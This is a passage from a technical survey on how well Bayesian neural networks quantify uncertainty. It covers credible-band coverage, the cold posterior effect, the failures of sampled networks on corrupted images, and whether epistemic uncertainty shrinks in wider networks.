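A function contains infinitely many unknown numbers, and a finite data set never outweighs the prior for all of them. Suppose we write the function as a sum of waves of increasing frequency, and the prior gives the amplitude of the $j$-th wave a standard deviation of $j^{-(\alpha+1/2)}$. A larger $\alpha$ means smoother functions. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, $n$ observations measure each amplitude with a variance of about $1/n$. That is more precise than the prior only for roughly the first

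$$J = n^{1/(2\alpha+1)}$$

waves. The posterior mean largely keeps these and shrinks the others towards zero. Ignoring constants, the posterior functions then lie about $J^{-\alpha}$ from their mean. If the true amplitudes fall off as $j^{-(\beta+1/2)}$, the missing waves add up to an error of about $J^{-\beta}$.

If the prior is too smooth, with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, 10,000 observations give a $J$ of about 6, a spread of about 0.025 and an error from missing waves of about 0.16, six times the spread. With a million observations, the spread is 0.004 and the error is 0.063, 16 times the spread. The spread shrinks faster than the error, so more data makes the coverage worse. If the prior is too rough instead, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=2$, 10,000 observations give a spread of about 0.046 and an error of only 0.002.

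Statisticians call this error smoothing bias. Longer chains cannot reduce it, because nearly all the sampled functions lack the same fine detail. A network with more weights than observations resembles the function example more than the single-number example, even though its number of weights is finite.

### Coverage for Gaussian processes

The theory is most precise for Gaussian processes, the limit of very wide Bayesian networks. Yang, Bhattacharya and Pati (2017), in *Frequentist coverage and sup-norm convergence rate in Gaussian process regression*, studied one fixed true function with a known noise level and many observations. They found that if the prior is rougher than the true function, a credible interval at a single input contains the function's true value slightly more often than its stated level. With one input variable, a 95% interval contains the true value 97.6% of the time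 in the limit of many observations for a prior of smoothness 2, and 96.9% of the time for a prior of smoothness 3.

The extra coverage has the same cause as the 98 per cent at $\theta=0$ in the example. The posterior variance includes the typical bias for functions drawn from the prior, but this true function is smoother, so its estimate has hardly any bias. For smoothness 2, noise in the estimate accounts for three quarters of the posterior variance. An interval of 1.96 posterior standard deviations on either side of the estimate therefore extends $1.96/\sqrt{0.75}=2.26$ standard deviations of the actual error, and a normal variable is within 2.26 standard deviations of its mean 97.6 per cent of the time.

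Yang and colleagues contrast this with earlier results on credible sets for whole functions. The coverage of those sets can fall far below the stated level or rise to 1, depending on how smooth the prior is compared with the truth. Intermediate coverage is less likely because a set for the whole function adds up the errors of many waves. The random variation in those errors largely averages out, so coverage depends mostly on whether the set is systematically too large or too small.

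So for Gaussian processes, the safe choice is a prior rougher than the true function. A user who doesn't know how smooth that function is cannot be sure the prior is rough enough.

### Networks with one Bayesian layer

Networks are harder to analyse because their functions depend on the weights in such a complicated way. Franssen and Szabó (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for nonparametric regression using Empirical Bayesian neural networks*, simplified the problem by making only the last layer Bayesian. Their method has three steps:

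1. Train an ordinary ReLU network on half of the data.
2. Remove its last layer and treat the outputs of the last hidden layer as $k$ fixed basis functions.
3. Put a prior on the $k$ coefficients that combine them, and compute the posterior from the other half of the data.

They measure coverage as how often a credible ball contains the whole true function. The ball is the set of functions within a certain average distance of the posterior mean, with the radius chosen so that the ball holds, say, 95 per cent of the posterior.

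Their theorem guarantees high coverage, but only after enlarging the ball by a constant times $\log^3 n$. For 1,000 observations, $\log^3 n$ is about 330. The theorem also has demanding conditions:

- The noise is Gaussian with a known variance, and the inputs are spread evenly.
- The user knows how smooth the true function is and sets the size of the network accordingly.
- Most of the network's weights are zero, and training gets close to the best possible fit.
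- The basis functions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so none is close to a copy of the others.

The last condition rules out a simple way to get a misleading posterior. If a network has a non-negative output, we can insert a layer with a single unit just before the end without changing the function it computes. The network then has one basis function instead of $k$. The posterior can only scale this function up or down, so it will be far too confident.

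The simulations used two known functions of one variable and ordinary dense networks without these restrictions. The table shows the results for the more difficult function, with 1,000 repetitions for each sample size.

| Observations | Average error of the posterior mean, in ball radii | Coverage, original ball | Enlarged by $\sqrt{\log n}$ | Enlarged by $\log n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0% | 83.4% | 93.4% |
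| 5,000 | 2.8 | 0% | 69.3% | 98.6% |
| 10,000 | 2.9 | 0% | 73.6% | 100% |
| 50,000 | 3.8 | 0% | 0.3% | 100% |

The original ball never contained the true function. The posterior of the last layer is an exact Gaussian that a computer can sample directly, so sampling error cannot be the reason. The posterior leaves out uncertainty about the basis functions, although the network learned them from noisy data. If no combination of them comes close to the true function, the ball's radius doesn't include the remaining distance. The proof needs the factor $\log^3 n$ for this part of the error.

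We can infer little from these results about a network in which every weight is random, because its posterior would include uncertainty about the basis functions. They do suggest caution about methods that train most of a network in the ordinary way and add a Bayesian last layer. Enlarging the ball by a factor of $\log n$ worked here, but it isn't guaranteed to work for other functions.

### Credible balls when every weight is random

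In *The surrogate Gibbs-posterior of a corrected stochastic MALA*, Bieringer, Kasieczka and colleagues (2023) call coverage guarantees for Bayesian neural networks a longstanding open problem. They make progress on networks with one hidden layer by computing the size of the credible ball from distances between weight settings instead of between functions.

They assume that changing the weights by some distance changes the function by at most a fixed constant $\Delta$ times that distance. If 95 per cent of the sampled weight settings lie within a distance $r$ of a central setting, 95 per cent of the sampled functions lie within $\Delta r$ of the central setting's function, and usually much closer. A radius based on weights is therefore larger than the posterior over functions requires, and this extra size makes a guarantee possible. The extra size can be very large, because weight settings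 that produce the same function can be far apart.

The other conditions are fairly mild. The true function and all the network functions stay within fixed limits, the noise is symmetric without extreme outliers, and the prior on the weights is uniform over a box. The guarantee applies to full-data sampling and to the paper's own sampler, which uses small batches in the Langevin step and the acceptance test.

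However, the posterior in their accuracy theorem is far from the usual one, because they weaken the influence of the data to prove that the sampled functions are close to the truth. For functions between $-1$ and 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.2, the strength they give as sufficient corresponds to assuming a noise variance of about 100 instead of 0.04. A stronger influence of the data may also work, since proofs often require more conservative settings than practice does. The bound on the squared error also grows with the ratio of weights to observations, so it is uninformative for networks with more weights than data.

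### A benchmark with known posteriors

Researchers can measure the coverage of a function band directly if they generate the true functions themselves. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They kept the real inputs of 13 data sets, such as measurements of wine and concrete, and replaced the outputs with values of a function drawn from a known prior, plus known noise. The functions came from Gaussian processes, sums of 200 regression trees, or Bayesian neural networks. Combining these data sets and priors with four noise patterns, two ways of choosing the training inputs and ten repetitions gave 3,120 problems. For each problem, they stored 1,000 draws from the posterior under the prior and noise that generated the data.

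The networks had one hidden layer of 50 tanh units, giving 301 to 1,151 weights and biases depending on the number of inputs. NUTS sampled these parameters with four chains, each with 500 warm-up steps and 250 recorded draws.

| Source of the true function | How the posterior was computed | Coverage of the 90% band | Range across 104 groups of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Exact formula | 0.899 | 0.880–0.932 |
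| Regression trees | MCMC, 250 chains | 0.902 | 0.881–0.921 |
| Neural network | NUTS, 4 chains | 0.901 | 0.838–0.957 |

Since the proof predicts 0.90 for an exact posterior, these figures mainly test the samplers. NUTS passed with much shorter chains than those that often failed in the experiments of Sommer and colleagues. It probably helped that the prior scaled the weights to keep the network's output moderate, and that the data came from that same prior. Wizgall and colleagues also replaced any problem in which R-hat exceeded 1.05 at any test input, so the 0.901 covers only runs that passed this convergence check. They replaced about 5 per cent of problems when the training inputs covered the whole range and 9 per cent when the inputs left out the outermost region.

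A sampler that ignored the data could still have the right coverage, because a band drawn from the prior also contains the true function 90 per cent of the time, though the band is very wide. Wizgall and colleagues ruled this out by checking that the posterior mean followed the true function. The median correlation between the two was 1.00 for the networks and at least 0.94 for the other families.

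The range is widest for the networks. The network functions are smooth, so a band that misses at one input tends to miss at nearby inputs too. The average over the ten true functions in each group is therefore only rough.

The benchmark also tested 17 methods that had to learn from the data without knowing the prior. None of them sampled a whole network with MCMC. The researchers compared each method's uncertainty estimate with the expected squared error of its prediction under the correct posterior, leaving out the noise:

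$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\mid\mathcal{D}\big)}_{\text{spread of the correct posterior}} \;+\; \underbrace{\big(\hat a(x)-m(x)\big)^2}_{\text{gap}},$$

where $\hat a(x)$ is the method's prediction and $m(x)$ is the correct posterior mean. Every method's estimates agreed more closely with the first term than with the sum. So they reflected how uncertain a correct analysis would be, but missed part of the method's own error.

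Methods did better when the true functions came from a prior similar to their own. Tree methods had an average rank of 9.0 on functions made of trees and 12.8 on the others, where lower is better. Neural network and Gaussian process methods improved by less than one rank on functions that matched their priors. The three best and two worst methods were the same for all three families of functions, and the researchers conclude that good performance does not require an exactly specified prior.

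This conclusion is about ranking inputs from least to most uncertain, because the benchmark scored the methods by rank correlation. A band that is ten times too narrow everywhere has the same rank correlation as a correct one, so the benchmark does not show how far a wrong prior would reduce coverage. In the single-number example, if the true values have a standard deviation of 3 while the model assumes 1, the average coverage of the 90% band drops to 54%. If their standard deviation is one third, it rises to 97%. Assuming too little variation therefore harms coverage much more than assuming too much.

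### Forecasts with several peaks

A correct posterior can also be less confident than users expect. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, computed exact forecasts by limiting the inner weights to a finite list of candidate settings $\Theta_1,\dots,\Theta_J$. The last layer keeps a Gaussian prior. For each candidate, the network is then a linear model with an exact Gaussian forecast, and the full forecast is a weighted average of these:

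$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D}) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} P(\Theta_j\mid\mathcal{D})\;\mathcal{N}\big(y;\,m_j(x),\,\gamma^2+v_j(x)\big).$$

Here $\gamma^2$ is the noise variance, and $m_j(x)$ and $v_j(x)$ are the mean and variance of the function under candidate $j$. If all candidates have equal prior probability, each one's weight is proportional to the probability it gives to the training outputs. The forecast doesn't use an MCMC chain, so it has no sampling error.

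In their first experiment, they drew 200,000 candidates from a Gaussian for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Several forecasts had more than one peak. With 10 input variables, up to 98 per cent of the candidates had a noticeable weight. With more input variables, and about as many hidden units as observations, often only one candidate did.

Random candidates might all miss some much better setting, so in a second experiment Fisher and Marzouk constructed 1,000 candidates that fit the training data equally well, close to the best fit they thought possible. These candidates still made different predictions for new inputs, and the forecasts again had several peaks. An approximation built around a single candidate would give a band that is too narrow.

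They then increased the number of observations, input variables and hidden units together, keeping their ratios fixed. The variance of the forecast grew instead of shrinking. They take this as a sign that the prior's influence never fully disappears in large Bayesian networks, and they doubt that such networks can make confident predictions.

The result is less troubling for calibration than it sounds. The experiment that tracked the variance had only 0.7 observations per input variable. Even a linear function has one unknown slope per input variable, so the data would leave 30 per cent of the directions in input space unconstrained, and a correct band should stay wide. The construction is guaranteed to work only if there are no more observations than input variables, so it doesn't show what happens with plentiful data.

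Fisher and Marzouk also point out that the finite list might create the separate peaks. With a continuous prior, other settings could fill the gaps and merge the peaks into a single broad one. They note that even then, a forecast based on one good candidate would be too confident.

### A known function and some house prices

In *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026), Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues tested samplers that move the weights along a path and change direction at random times. The ZigZag sampler follows straight lines, and the Boomerang sampler follows ellipses around a trained network. The "sticky" versions use a prior that gives each weight some probability of being exactly zero.

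One of their tests has a known true function,

$$f(x) = 0.3\tanh(x) + 1.5\,e^{-(x-0.5)^2/0.05},$$

which is nearly flat apart from a sharp bump at 0.5. The data were 60 observations with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, a third of them placed between 0 and 1 to help the network find the bump. The network had one hidden layer of 100 units.

All the methods found the bump but slightly underestimated its peak, as expected from smoothing bias. With a Gaussian prior, the predictions also wiggled where the true function is flat. Three samplers with this prior, including NUTS, had test errors between 0.115 and 0.116. The sticky samplers reached 0.109 and followed the flat parts closely. If the test data contain the same noise, the typical error in the function itself was about 0.057 under the Gaussian prior and 0.043 under the sticky prior.

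The close agreement among the three samplers suggests that the larger error came from the prior, not from the sampling. The researchers did not report how often the function bands contained the true function, although they could have calculated this in their example.

For the Boston housing data, where the true function is unknown, they report the coverage of the 90% predictive band instead. The table shows averages over five random splits, and each coverage figure has a standard error of 2 to 3 percentage points. The sticky results use a prior that gives each weight a 10% chance of being non-zero.

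| Method | Coverage, 752 parameters | Test error | Coverage, 5,852 parameters | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUTS | 91% | 2.86 | 89% | 2.73 |
| ZigZag | 91% | 2.88 | 88% | 2.78 |
| Boomerang | 90% | 2.88 | 82% | 2.75 |
| Sticky ZigZag | 92% | 3.07 | 87% | 2.99 |
| Sticky Boomerang | 90% | 3.07 | 81% | 2.89 |
| Variational, sparse | 92% | 3.27 | 89% | 3.62 |

On the small network, coverage was close to 90 per cent for every method, including the variational approximation, which had the largest test error. Each network learned its noise level from the data, so we can infer little about the function bands from these figures.

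On the larger network, the Boomerang bands were too narrow because of the sampler. NUTS targeted the same posterior as the ordinary Boomerang sampler, and its coverage was 89 per cent. When Arnstad and colleagues started four chains from different trained networks, the Boomerang chains stayed close to where they began. The trained networks had overfitted the data and underestimated the noise, which made the ellipses around them small. The NUTS chains all moved to the same higher noise level.

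## How do the prior and the noise model distort the uncertainty?

Even a perfect sampler reproduces any flaw in the prior or the likelihood. The best-known sign of such flaws is that making a Bayesian network's posterior narrower than Bayes' rule allows has often improved its predictions. Accurately sampled networks also do surprisingly badly on corrupted images, and large networks can show too little epistemic uncertainty. Each of these problems may instead result from errors in approximating the posterior.

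### Posterior temperature

A posterior with temperature $T$ has the density

$$p_T(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; \big[\,p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,\big]^{1/T}.$$

$T=1$ gives the ordinary posterior, and a value below 1 gives a sharper one, called a cold posterior. With $T=0.1$, the posterior is the same as if every training example appeared ten times and the Gaussian prior were about a third as wide. Some researchers apply the temperature only to the likelihood. Aitchison (2020) points out in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* that, with a Gaussian prior, this differs from the formula above only in the width of the prior.

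Where the posterior is roughly Gaussian, cooling multiplies its standard deviation by $\sqrt{T}$. At $T=0.01$, the shell containing the million-dimensional Gaussian's probability shrinks from radius 1,000 to 100. If the function changes roughly linearly across the posterior, the function band narrows by about the same factor. So a user who picks $T=0.01$ because it improves accuracy also makes the function band about ten times narrower, whether or not it was too wide.

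### The cold posterior effect

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Wenzel, Roth and colleagues drew attention to the problem by using a small-batch sampler on a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and a CNN-LSTM for IMDB film reviews. At temperature $T=1$, both predicted worse than a single network trained by SGD. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and log-likelihood improved markedly below $T=0.1$, and even $T=0.0001$ was better than $T=1$. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

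Wenzel and colleagues also found that many earlier papers had used low temperatures, sometimes by accident. One paper used $T=1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, because of a programming mistake. They knew of no published Bayesian deep learning method that performed well at $T=1$.

If the prior and likelihood are right, $T=1$ gives the best expected log-likelihood, so *How good is the Bayes posterior in deep neural networks really?* looks for a fault in the sampler, the likelihood or the prior. To test the sampler, the paper uses data generated from small networks drawn from the prior, so the model is correct by construction. HMC and the small-batch sampler both did best at $T=1$. According to Matt Graham's undated notes on the paper, these networks had at most three layers of ten units and learned from 100 examples. Graham questions whether the result carries over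 to realistic models.

Wenzel and colleagues found more signs that the prior is a problem. When they drew weights for the ResNet-20 from a standard Gaussian, a typical draw assigned nearly all the training images to the same few classes, which is an implausible prior belief about photographs. Changing the width of the Gaussian did not remove the effect, and the best temperature was well below 1 at every width they tried. In fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, the best temperature fell as they added layers or units.

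### Data augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues used Wenzel's code to rerun the CIFAR-10 experiment with and without data augmentation. They also compared batch normalisation with filter response normalisation.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, $T=1$ | Accuracy, $T=0.1$ | Log-likelihood, $T=1$ | Log-likelihood, $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | −0.376 | −0.282 |
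| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | −0.434 | −0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | −0.401 | −0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | −0.471 | −0.574 |

Under both kinds of normalisation, cooling helped when the data were augmented and hurt when they were not. The sampler was the same in all four rows, so its errors alone cannot explain the reversal.

Augmentation can make a low temperature reasonable because it obscures how much data there is. Wenzel and colleagues shifted each image by up to four pixels in each direction and mirrored half of them, which gives $9\times 9\times 2 = 162$ possible versions of every image. The sampler uses one version per pass, so over a long run each version counts as 1/162 of an observation. If the versions were independent, each should count as a full observation, which is equivalent to a likelihood temperature of 1/162, or about 0.006. They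 are far from independent, so a sensible value lies between 0.006 and 1.

Data augmentation can't explain the effect on the film reviews, because none was used. Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10 and got their best accuracy and log-likelihood at $T=1$. When they ran Wenzel's code with its default settings, it reached 85.5 per cent accuracy at $T=1$, compared with 81 per cent in the original paper. The original effect on the reviews may therefore have come largely from the sampler's settings.

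Augmentation does not explain every case of the cold posterior effect. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) cites 2022 work by Nabarro and colleagues in which the effect persisted even with a principled Bayesian treatment of augmentation.

### Curated labels and overstated noise

Aitchison blames the likelihood, because of how people build image data sets. The CIFAR-10 labellers had instructions that including a wrong image was worse than leaving out a right one, and one of the data set's creators then checked every label. Suppose $S$ people label each image independently and the image enters the data set only if they all agree. If the network gives a label $y$ the probability $p(y\mid x,\theta)$ for one labeller, the probability that all of them choose it is

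$$p(y\mid x,\theta)^S.$$

The usual likelihood counts only one labeller. The correct likelihood counts all $S$ labellers, which has the same effect as a likelihood temperature of $1/S$, apart from a term for the images that were thrown away. With five labellers, a network that gives the label a probability of 0.99 has 1.6 times the likelihood of one that gives it 0.9, compared with 1.1 times for one labeller, so the data favour confident networks more strongly.

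To test this on real data, Aitchison made two data sets from Galaxy Zoo 2, whose galaxy images have about 50 labels each. One contained 12,500 random images, and the other, curated set contained the 12,500 images with the most agreement among labellers. As the temperature fell, the test error and log-likelihood improved by a factor of about three on the curated set but changed by only about 20 per cent on the random set. On CIFAR-10 images, also with about 50 labels each, training on one label per image gave a strong cold posterior effect, and training on all the labels nearly removed it. Adding random errors to the labels also removed the effect, and with enough errors $T=1$ performed better than lower temperatures.

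These experiments show that label reliability matters, but not that curation caused the effect in Wenzel's experiment, where turning off augmentation removed the effect even though the labels were just as curated. Curation is also hard to separate from difficulty, since galaxies that everyone agrees on are easier to classify.

A related explanation applies however the labels were collected. In regression, a separate noise level $\sigma$ sets how closely the model fits the data. The usual classification likelihood has no such setting, so a network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 models one label in ten as noise, even if nearly all labels are right. Cheng and colleagues list Kapoor and colleagues (2022) among those who attribute the effect to a misspecified likelihood of this sort. Cooling acts as a crude noise setting. To reach half of the highest possible likelihood for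 an example, a network needs to give the label a probability of 0.5 at $T=1$ and 0.93 at $T=0.1$.

Graham does a similar calculation in the notes but reaches a different conclusion. Cooling shifts the likelihood curve without changing its shape much, so Graham suggests that its main effect is to narrow the prior. But Wenzel and colleagues tried narrower priors at $T=1$ and did not get the same improvement. The shift is also large enough to matter, since it determines how confident a network must be to fit the data well.

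### Underfitting and the prior

All of these explanations are consistent with a posterior that fits the training data too loosely. Cooling always tightens the fit, because the average potential energy $U$ over the posterior changes with the inverse temperature as

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[U]}{d(1/T)} = -\mathrm{Var}(U),$$

which is never positive. So if cooling also improves the forecast for new data, the ordinary posterior was probably underfitting. One of the papers that Marek and colleagues cite makes this its title: *If there is no underfitting, there is no cold posterior effect*. Underfitting is more a description than a cause, though, and it could come from augmentation, the noise model or the prior.

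Fortuin and colleagues (2022) found that priors with heavier tails than a Gaussian, which allow occasional large weights, improved predictions and weakened the cold posterior effect in some networks. Those results came from small-batch MCMC, but in a supplementary experiment with mean-field variational inference, changing the prior had little effect.

Izmailov and colleagues found that the prior mattered less with HMC. On the film reviews, Gaussian, mixture-of-two-Gaussians and heavier-tailed logistic priors gave accuracies of 86.6, 86.3 and 86.9 per cent. Over a wide range of Gaussian widths, HMC always beat ordinary training. They suggest that a wide prior makes individual networks too confident, but that averaging them corrects this. For some CIFAR-10 test images, the sampled networks switched between giving the true class a probability near 1 and one near 0. The average can still be well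 calibrated, but only if the chain visits the confident answers in the right proportions.

### Cold posteriors in 2025 and 2026

Sommer and Rügamer (2026) treat the cold posterior effect as a misconception that has held sampling back. They attribute much of the effect to data augmentation and the classification likelihood, and argue that it does not show the Bayesian posterior to be the wrong target. This fairly summarizes the HMC results, but it is less clear for reinforcement learning. In *Priors Matter* (2025), a Bayesian version of Q-learning, which learns how valuable each action is, performed better at lower temperatures on small Atari-style games, with 50 runs per setting. The learner in these experiments starts with little data, and the paper cites a proof that, under certain conditions, tempering stops affecting predictions when the sample is large.

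Cheng and colleagues tested whether the approximation itself can create the cold posterior effect. They used MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 without augmentation, four families of prior and temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$, but no MCMC. The effect depended strongly on the approximation method and little on the family of prior. Mean-field variational inference had a strong effect, the Laplace approximation gave mixed results, and groups of networks that repel one another in weight space were nearly unaffected.

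The three-unit triangle network shows how a mean-field approximation could benefit from cooling. Its function is certain outside an interval only because the contributions of its weights cancel. A mean-field approximation treats the weights as independent, so it loses this cancellation and adds variance to the prediction. A lower temperature removes some of that variance. Cheng and colleagues cite an analysis by Odgers and colleagues (2026) that supports this account. A cold posterior effect found with variational inference is therefore weak evidence about the exact posterior.

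They advise practitioners to choose the inference method first and then tune the temperature on validation data. This is sensible for forecasts but offers little guidance on the function band, because a validation score mostly reflects the averaged forecast, while the temperature directly changes the band's width. They also chose their own settings by validation accuracy, which does not necessarily favour the best uncertainty.

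### Corrupted images

CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five intensities. HMC did worse on these images than SGLD or a deep ensemble. Its average accuracy was 70.9 per cent, compared with 75.4 per cent for variational inference and 71.0 per cent for a single SGD network. HMC's log-likelihoods were also poor for most corruptions, so its confidence did not fall suitably along with its accuracy.

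Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) tried to explain this in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. Covariate shift means the inputs come from a different distribution than in training, while the relation between input and output stays the same. On images with the strongest pixelation, the averaged HMC prediction was right 44 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for an ordinary trained network.

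They then ran HMC on smaller networks for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When fog or extra brightness was added to the MNIST images, a convolutional network with a Laplace prior did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten trained networks stayed above 90 per cent accuracy. On photographed house numbers, the sampled convolutional networks were almost 20 percentage points less accurate than ordinarily trained ones. These HMC runs used a single chain with 90 recorded draws, so they sample the posterior less reliably than the larger study did, but the explanation does not depend on a sampling error.

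### Weights that the training data never test

In MNIST, the pixels near the edge of the image are black, with value zero, in every training image. A hidden unit in the first layer receives the input

$$z = \sum_k x_k w_k + b.$$

If $x_k = 0$ for every training image, the weight $w_k$ never affects an output, so the likelihood does not depend on it. When the prior treats $w_k$ as independent of the other weights, Bayes' rule gives

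$$p(w_k, \theta_{\text{rest}}\mid\mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; p(w_k)\times p(\theta_{\text{rest}})\,p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta_{\text{rest}}).$$

The posterior for $w_k$ is exactly its prior, however many images the network has seen.

Suppose the prior variance is 0.2 and a corruption raises 100 of these pixels to 0.5. They add random noise to the unit's input, with variance $100\times 0.5^2\times 0.2 = 5$ and standard deviation 2.24. A hundred equally bright pixels in the middle of the image would contribute about as much, because the weights on ordinary pixels mostly keep a similar width.

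Averaging over many sampled networks does not cancel the noise, because the activation function is applied before the averaging. A ReLU unit whose input would be 0 without the noise should output 0. With the noise, it outputs a positive number in half of the sampled networks and 0 in the others, which averages to 0.89. Every hidden unit in the layer is affected in the same way, and the later layers have never received such signals. In a model that is linear in its weights, the noise would cancel in the average and only widen the uncertainty band.

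Ordinary training avoids this because weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, shrinks $w_k$ towards zero and no training example counteracts it. The edge pixels then have no effect on the trained network's predictions. Deep ensembles average such networks, so the edge pixels don't affect their predictions either. Without weight decay, these weights would keep their random starting values.

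The same thing happens with any linear relation that holds throughout the training data. If two pixels are always equal, with value $x$, the fit depends only on $w_1+w_2$, and $w_1-w_2$ keeps its prior distribution. If a corruption makes the pixels differ by $\delta$, the unit receives

$$(w_1+w_2)\,x + \tfrac12(w_1-w_2)\,\delta,$$

and the second term is random. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proved this for general linear relations in fully connected networks. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the image, the relation has to hold within every patch that the filter sees.

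The experiments agree with the theory. Along directions in which the training images hardly vary, the sampled first-layer weights followed the prior almost exactly, while the trained weights were close to zero. Noise added along the 50 directions of least variation hurt the Bayesian average but not the trained network, and noise along the 50 directions of most variation affected both about equally. The theory also fits the pattern across types of corruption, since noise breaks relations between neighbouring pixels but rotating or shifting an image mostly preserves them.

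SGLD also adds random noise to weights that the data do not constrain, so a long run should spread them to their prior width. Yet SGLD was the most accurate method on the corrupted images, so the linear relations are probably only part of the reason for HMC's poor result.

### Priors for corrupted inputs

Lowering the temperature should reduce the noise from these random weights. At $T=0.01$ their distribution is a tenth as wide, and the noise in the example falls from 2.24 to 0.22. Izmailov and colleagues found that $T=0.001$ closed the gap to SGD for a small MNIST network tested on noisy digits. In the later study, $T=0.01$ also improved accuracy for some kinds of noise, but it made accuracy worse for brightness changes and stripes and gave little improvement on average. Heavier-tailed Laplace priors did not solve the problem either, because they leave the unused weights just as free to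 vary.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues instead matched the prior to the inputs. Their EmpCov prior gives the weights entering each first-layer unit the distribution

$$\mathcal{N}(0,\;\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. In a direction in which the inputs vary a lot, the weights have a wide prior. In a direction in which they never vary, the variance is only $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.0001$, the 100 switched-on pixels would add noise of 0.05 instead of 2.24. The prior uses the inputs but not the labels.

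With this prior, a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10 became competitive with deep ensembles, and improved most on noise and on images from other sources. The prior barely helped a convolutional network on MNIST, so the researchers designed a second one that limits the sum of the weights in each filter. Ordinary training was still better on low-contrast CIFAR-10 images.

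The EmpCov prior improves accuracy by treating variation absent from the training data as irrelevant. This suits edge pixels in photographs of digits, but a user may also want a warning when an input contains something new. Under the standard prior, the sampled networks disagree about such an input, and the function band widens as it should. The EmpCov prior removes most of that disagreement. Someone who wants to recognise unfamiliar inputs could reasonably prefer the standard prior, even though its predictions on them are worse.

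### Does the uncertainty shrink in larger networks?

Classifiers need a different measure of epistemic uncertainty from the function variance used in regression. The usual choice is the mutual information between the label and the weights:

$$I = \mathrm{H}\big(\text{average forecast}\big) - \text{average of }\mathrm{H}\big(\text{each network's forecast}\big).$$

The entropy $\mathrm{H}$ measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. The first section compared two cases: one where every sampled network gives class 1 a probability of 0.7, and one where half give 0.5 and half give 0.9. The average forecast has an entropy of 0.611 in both cases, but the mutual information is 0 in the first and 0.102 in the second.

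Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that larger networks can show less uncertainty than smaller ones, even though they can fit the same data in more ways. They varied the width of networks with two hidden layers and the number of training images, then measured uncertainty as mutual information, using ensembles of ten networks and Monte Carlo dropout. On MNIST, mutual information fell as the networks became wider. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks trained on few images, where they had expected a peak. In that region, it was worse than guessing at telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, although the networks' accuracy was good for their type.

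Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes that a wide network itself behaves like an ensemble. If we train ten large ensembles and treat each one's averaged forecast as a single model, the ten will agree closely, because averaging over $M$ networks cuts the standard deviation of the forecast by a factor of $\sqrt{M}$. With 64 networks in each, the ensembles disagree only an eighth as much as single networks do. The uncertainty remains, hidden inside each ensemble. Kirsch confirmed this with 24 larger networks trained on CIFAR-10, grouped in different ways.

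The step from ensembles to single wide networks is more speculative. Kirsch found that the mutual information fell as MNIST networks became wider, while their accuracy stayed the same. Splitting a large network into smaller parts recovered some of the uncertainty. Despite its lower values, the mutual information still separated digits from pictures of clothing, and did so slightly better in wider networks.

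Kirsch also points to the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which training from different random starts leads to the same function. This holds exactly only if the networks output zero before training. With ordinary random starts, the trained networks still disagree somewhat away from the data, even at infinite width, because their starting functions differ.

Neither study used MCMC for these tests, and there is good reason to doubt that the finding carries over to it. Ensembles and dropout measure how much the results of training vary, whereas an exact posterior depends on the prior over functions. If the prior variance of the weights is inversely proportional to the width, a very wide Bayesian network approaches a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty about the function does not vanish between data points. In the two-cluster test of Foong and colleagues, HMC already came close to this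 limit with 50 hidden units. If the prior variance instead stays fixed, functions drawn from the prior vary more as the network gets wider.

In the experiments of Wenzel and colleagues, larger networks needed more cooling, which also points the other way. It suggests a posterior that is too broad instead of too narrow, although data augmentation may have contributed. The effect is less clear when sampling starts from trained networks. If those networks agree too much and each chain stays close to its start, the sampled functions may also agree too much. A direct test would be to run long chains at several widths and compare the spread of their sampled functions.

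### Is a Gaussian on the weights a belief about functions?

The more general objection is that nobody has beliefs about individual weights, so a Gaussian prior over them is arbitrary. Carles Gelada and Jacob Buckman have argued that this undermines Bayesian neural networks. A large network can fit every training label and still give wrong answers on all new images. Its likelihood can be as high as that of a network that generalises well, so the prior has to favour the better network, and there is no obvious reason why independent Gaussians should do this.

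In *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wilson (2019) responds to such criticism by arguing that the relevant prior is the one over functions, which depends on the architecture as well as the weights. A convolutional network with vague priors on its weights still favours functions that treat an object similarly wherever it appears in the image. The ability to fit random labels shows that a network can represent many functions, but not that they are equally probable under its prior. Wilson also argues that solutions that generalise well tend to lie in wide, flat regions, which take up more volume and so count for more in a Bayesian average.

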